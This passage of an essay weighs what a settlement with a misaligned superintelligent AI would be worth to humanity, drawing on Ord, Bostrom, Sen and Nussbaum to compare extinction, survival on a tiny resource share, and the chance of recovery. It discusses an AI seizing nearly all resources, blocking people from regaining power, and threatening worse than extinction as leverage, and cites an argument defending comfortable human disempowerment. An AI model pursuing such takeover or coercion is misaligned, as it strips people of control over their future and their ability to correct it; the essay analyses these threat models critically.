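One participant felt that the difference between extinction and a millionth of the reachable universe was bigger than the difference between a millionth and a fifth. Under the proportional rule, the second difference is about 200,000 times as large. Few people seem to hold that rule so strictly when they imagine the outcomes, although this may only be because people are bad at imagining large numbers. Either way, the objection about warnings is sound, because people learn very little about their own chances from a forecast that lumps together everyone's death and a comfortable life in 800 galaxies.

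### Control over one's own affairs

People could be comfortable on a billionth of the resources and still have no say in their future. The philosopher Toby Ord observes in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an excerpt from his book, that humanity can choose its own future and chimpanzees can't. Chimpanzees in a good reserve may be safe and well fed, but people decide where its boundaries are.

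Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed an account of well-being that treats this kind of freedom as part of a good life. They judge a life by a person's capabilities, meaning what the person is actually able to do and be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach*, a real freedom requires all the means needed to use it, so a formal right alone is not enough. Nussbaum's *Creating Capabilities* (2011) repeats Sen's example of a starving person and a fasting person, who are equally undernourished, although only the fasting person could choose to eat. People who live on an AI's deliveries may be as well nourished as farmers with their own land, but they have fewer capabilities because they can't go on eating if the AI decides to stop delivering.

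Sen gives no fixed list of capabilities and sets no threshold. Nussbaum lists ten and holds that a just society must bring everyone up to a minimum level of each. One of the ten is control over one's environment, which includes taking part in politics, holding property on equal terms with others and being free from unwarranted searches. In Ethos' *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she says a capability combines a person's own development with outside opportunity. An AI could educate people very well and still deny them the opportunity to govern themselves.

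Nussbaum's approach also limits what a settlement may contain, even if everyone accepts it. She writes that nearly all who use the approach would prohibit slavery even if a majority favoured it or people agreed to it by contract. She adds that a government must not make respectful treatment optional, for example by giving every citizen a penny and humiliating anyone who keeps it instead of paying it back.

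The philosopher Alison Jaggar has criticised Nussbaum for paying too little attention to unequal power, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*. That criticism applies strongly to a settlement with an AI. A list of entitlements sets out what people are owed, but they would still need a way to make the AI provide it. This is why the power to correct an AI is a separate good in Mohseni's model, where the AI grants it only if it cares enough about people.

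Control matters for survival as well. Sen has argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. Governments there have to face voters and critics if they let people starve. When famine struck Bengal in 1943, it was under British rule, and its people couldn't vote out the government that failed them. People who depended on an AI they couldn't influence would also lack this protection, however generous their share was at first.

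### Catastrophe without extinction

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would do this, and so would a permanent collapse of civilisation. Ord adds a third possibility, an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". A dark age that eventually ended would not count, however terrible.

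A comfortable life on one billionth of the resources could contain a great deal of value, so it doesn't fit Ord's description of a dystopia very well. It fits his broader definition better, because most of what humanity could have become would be lost forever. The forum post *Existential risk is badly named* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Permanently losing all but a billionth of the reachable resources would be drastic, at least for anyone who values resources in proportion to their amount.

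But Bostrom's "its" refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth, which would include an AI built by people. How much is lost therefore depends on what the AI does with the rest. Under the proportional rule, the loss would be 99% if a resource were worth only 1% as much in the AI's hands as in human hands, and there would be no loss if it were worth just as much. Barnett has argued that advanced AIs will probably have rich preferences, and perhaps experiences, that matter morally, and that it would be wrong to dismiss them because they aren't biological. Barnett also expects AIs to have more interesting goals than usual examples like calculating digits of pi, but there is little evidence so far about what a misaligned AI would value.

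Even if Barnett is right, his argument doesn't justify a settlement that starves people. He defends only disempowerment that leaves people comfortable, and compares it to the decline of Europe's landowners during the Industrial Revolution, when many lost influence but stayed rich.

### The chance of recovery

After an ordinary disaster, people can rebuild because the land and minerals are still there. If a war destroyed 99% of the world economy, growth of 2% a year would restore it in about 230 years. Under a permanent settlement, the AI holds everything outside the human share. People could become more productive within that share, but it would remain a billionth of the total. To get more, they would need the AI's permission or the power to force it.

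Even a very small chance of recovery matters a lot under the proportional rule. Suppose people had a one-in-a-million chance of regaining a fifth of all resources. That chance would be worth 200 times as much as the billionth they already held. Raising the chance to two in a million would add more value than multiplying their guaranteed share by a hundred. People who accept this rule should care less about the size of their guaranteed share than about whether they can renegotiate the terms.

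Recovery is a kind of insurance for people who care mainly about having enough, because they may need a way to respond if the AI starts to take away what they have.

The chance of recovery could also shrink over time. The AI would use up resources as it expanded, and it would have a reason to stop people from becoming strong enough to challenge it. Nussbaum notes that people can lose an ability if they never get to use it. After several generations without self-government, people might no longer know how to run a country, even if the AI offered them one.

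### Is survival on poor terms better than extinction?

Extinction ends all of these goods at once, and nothing can reverse it. Most people also want to keep living even in great hardship. *Existential risk is badly named* argues that preventing extinction would be a priority under most ethical and empirical views, while the importance of preventing a permanent loss of potential that falls short of extinction depends more on one's views. People who see no value in spreading across the galaxies still have a reason to object to everyone's death.

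Because the Lakota survived decades of short rations, their descendants were able to sue the United States and win.

In another forum discussion, one writer doubted that everyone dying was importantly different from a majority suffering or dying. Someone answered that the difference is whether the human endeavour continues, and added that this endeavour could be permanently crippled even if everyone survived, because people would have no prospect of getting more than the AI left them.

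The case against survival is strongest if people's lives would be worse than not living at all. As an illustration, each good generation counts as 1 and each bad one as −1. If each bad generation has a 1% chance of being the last before the terms of the peace improve, people can expect about 100 bad generations, and survival is better overall only if more than about 100 good ones follow. If the terms can never change, every generation adds to the loss, and extinction would be the lesser evil.

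This calculation lets happy descendants make up for the misery of earlier people, which many would reject. It also requires someone to judge that other people's lives are worse than nothing. People in poverty, prison or chronic pain often disagree when outsiders judge their lives this way, so a hungry life under an AI shouldn't automatically count as −1. The judgement is easier to defend for constant severe suffering with no way out.

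Such suffering seems less likely than neglect, because an AI would gain little from causing it. Dillon considers one exception, where an AI that could credibly threaten something worse than extinction might get people to accept even less than they would to avoid being killed. Dillon doubts this would happen, because carrying out the threat would probably use resources the AI wanted for other things.

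### Accepting poor terms and risking them

Once a hostile AI exists, people have to compare its offer with war or extinction, and a share that keeps a tenth of them alive may be the best they can get. Before anyone has built the AI, they can also compare that share with what they already have. The same terms can therefore be worth accepting once the AI exists, yet bad enough that building it isn't worth the risk.

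Dillon considers settlements that are better than extinction but too small to support the present population. He doesn't think the survival, and eventual flourishing, of a small fraction of humanity is a very compelling reason to hurry AI if people expect it to be misaligned. More than 6.5 billion people live on less than $30 a day, and part of the case for advanced AI is that it could make them much richer. That case is weaker if the likely settlement can't maintain even their current living standards.

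*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if AI would give humanity a tiny share of the universe within 10 years, people could do far better in the long term by waiting, even if it took 1,000 years to build superintelligence safely. Nearly all the threats to human survival over that time would come from people, and a world that held off superintelligence for that long could probably control those threats too.

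The argument depends on people being able to wait. If an attempted pause failed after a few years, they might face the same AI on no better terms. The argument also offers little to those who care most about people alive today, all of whom would die long before the 1,000 years were over. The post acknowledges that the main remaining reason to hurry is to improve the health of people alive today and extend their lives.

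That reason can justify some very unequal settlements. Suppose people have 40 more years to live without AI, and a settlement would keep one in ten alive, chosen at random. If the survivors lived for 300 years, each person could expect 30 years on average, so hurrying would be a bad bet. If they lived for 1,000 years, the average would be 100 and the bet would look good. But nine people in ten would still starve. By Frankfurt's and Nussbaum's standards, that would be a failure, because both require enough for each person and don't let one person's extra centuries make up for another's early death.
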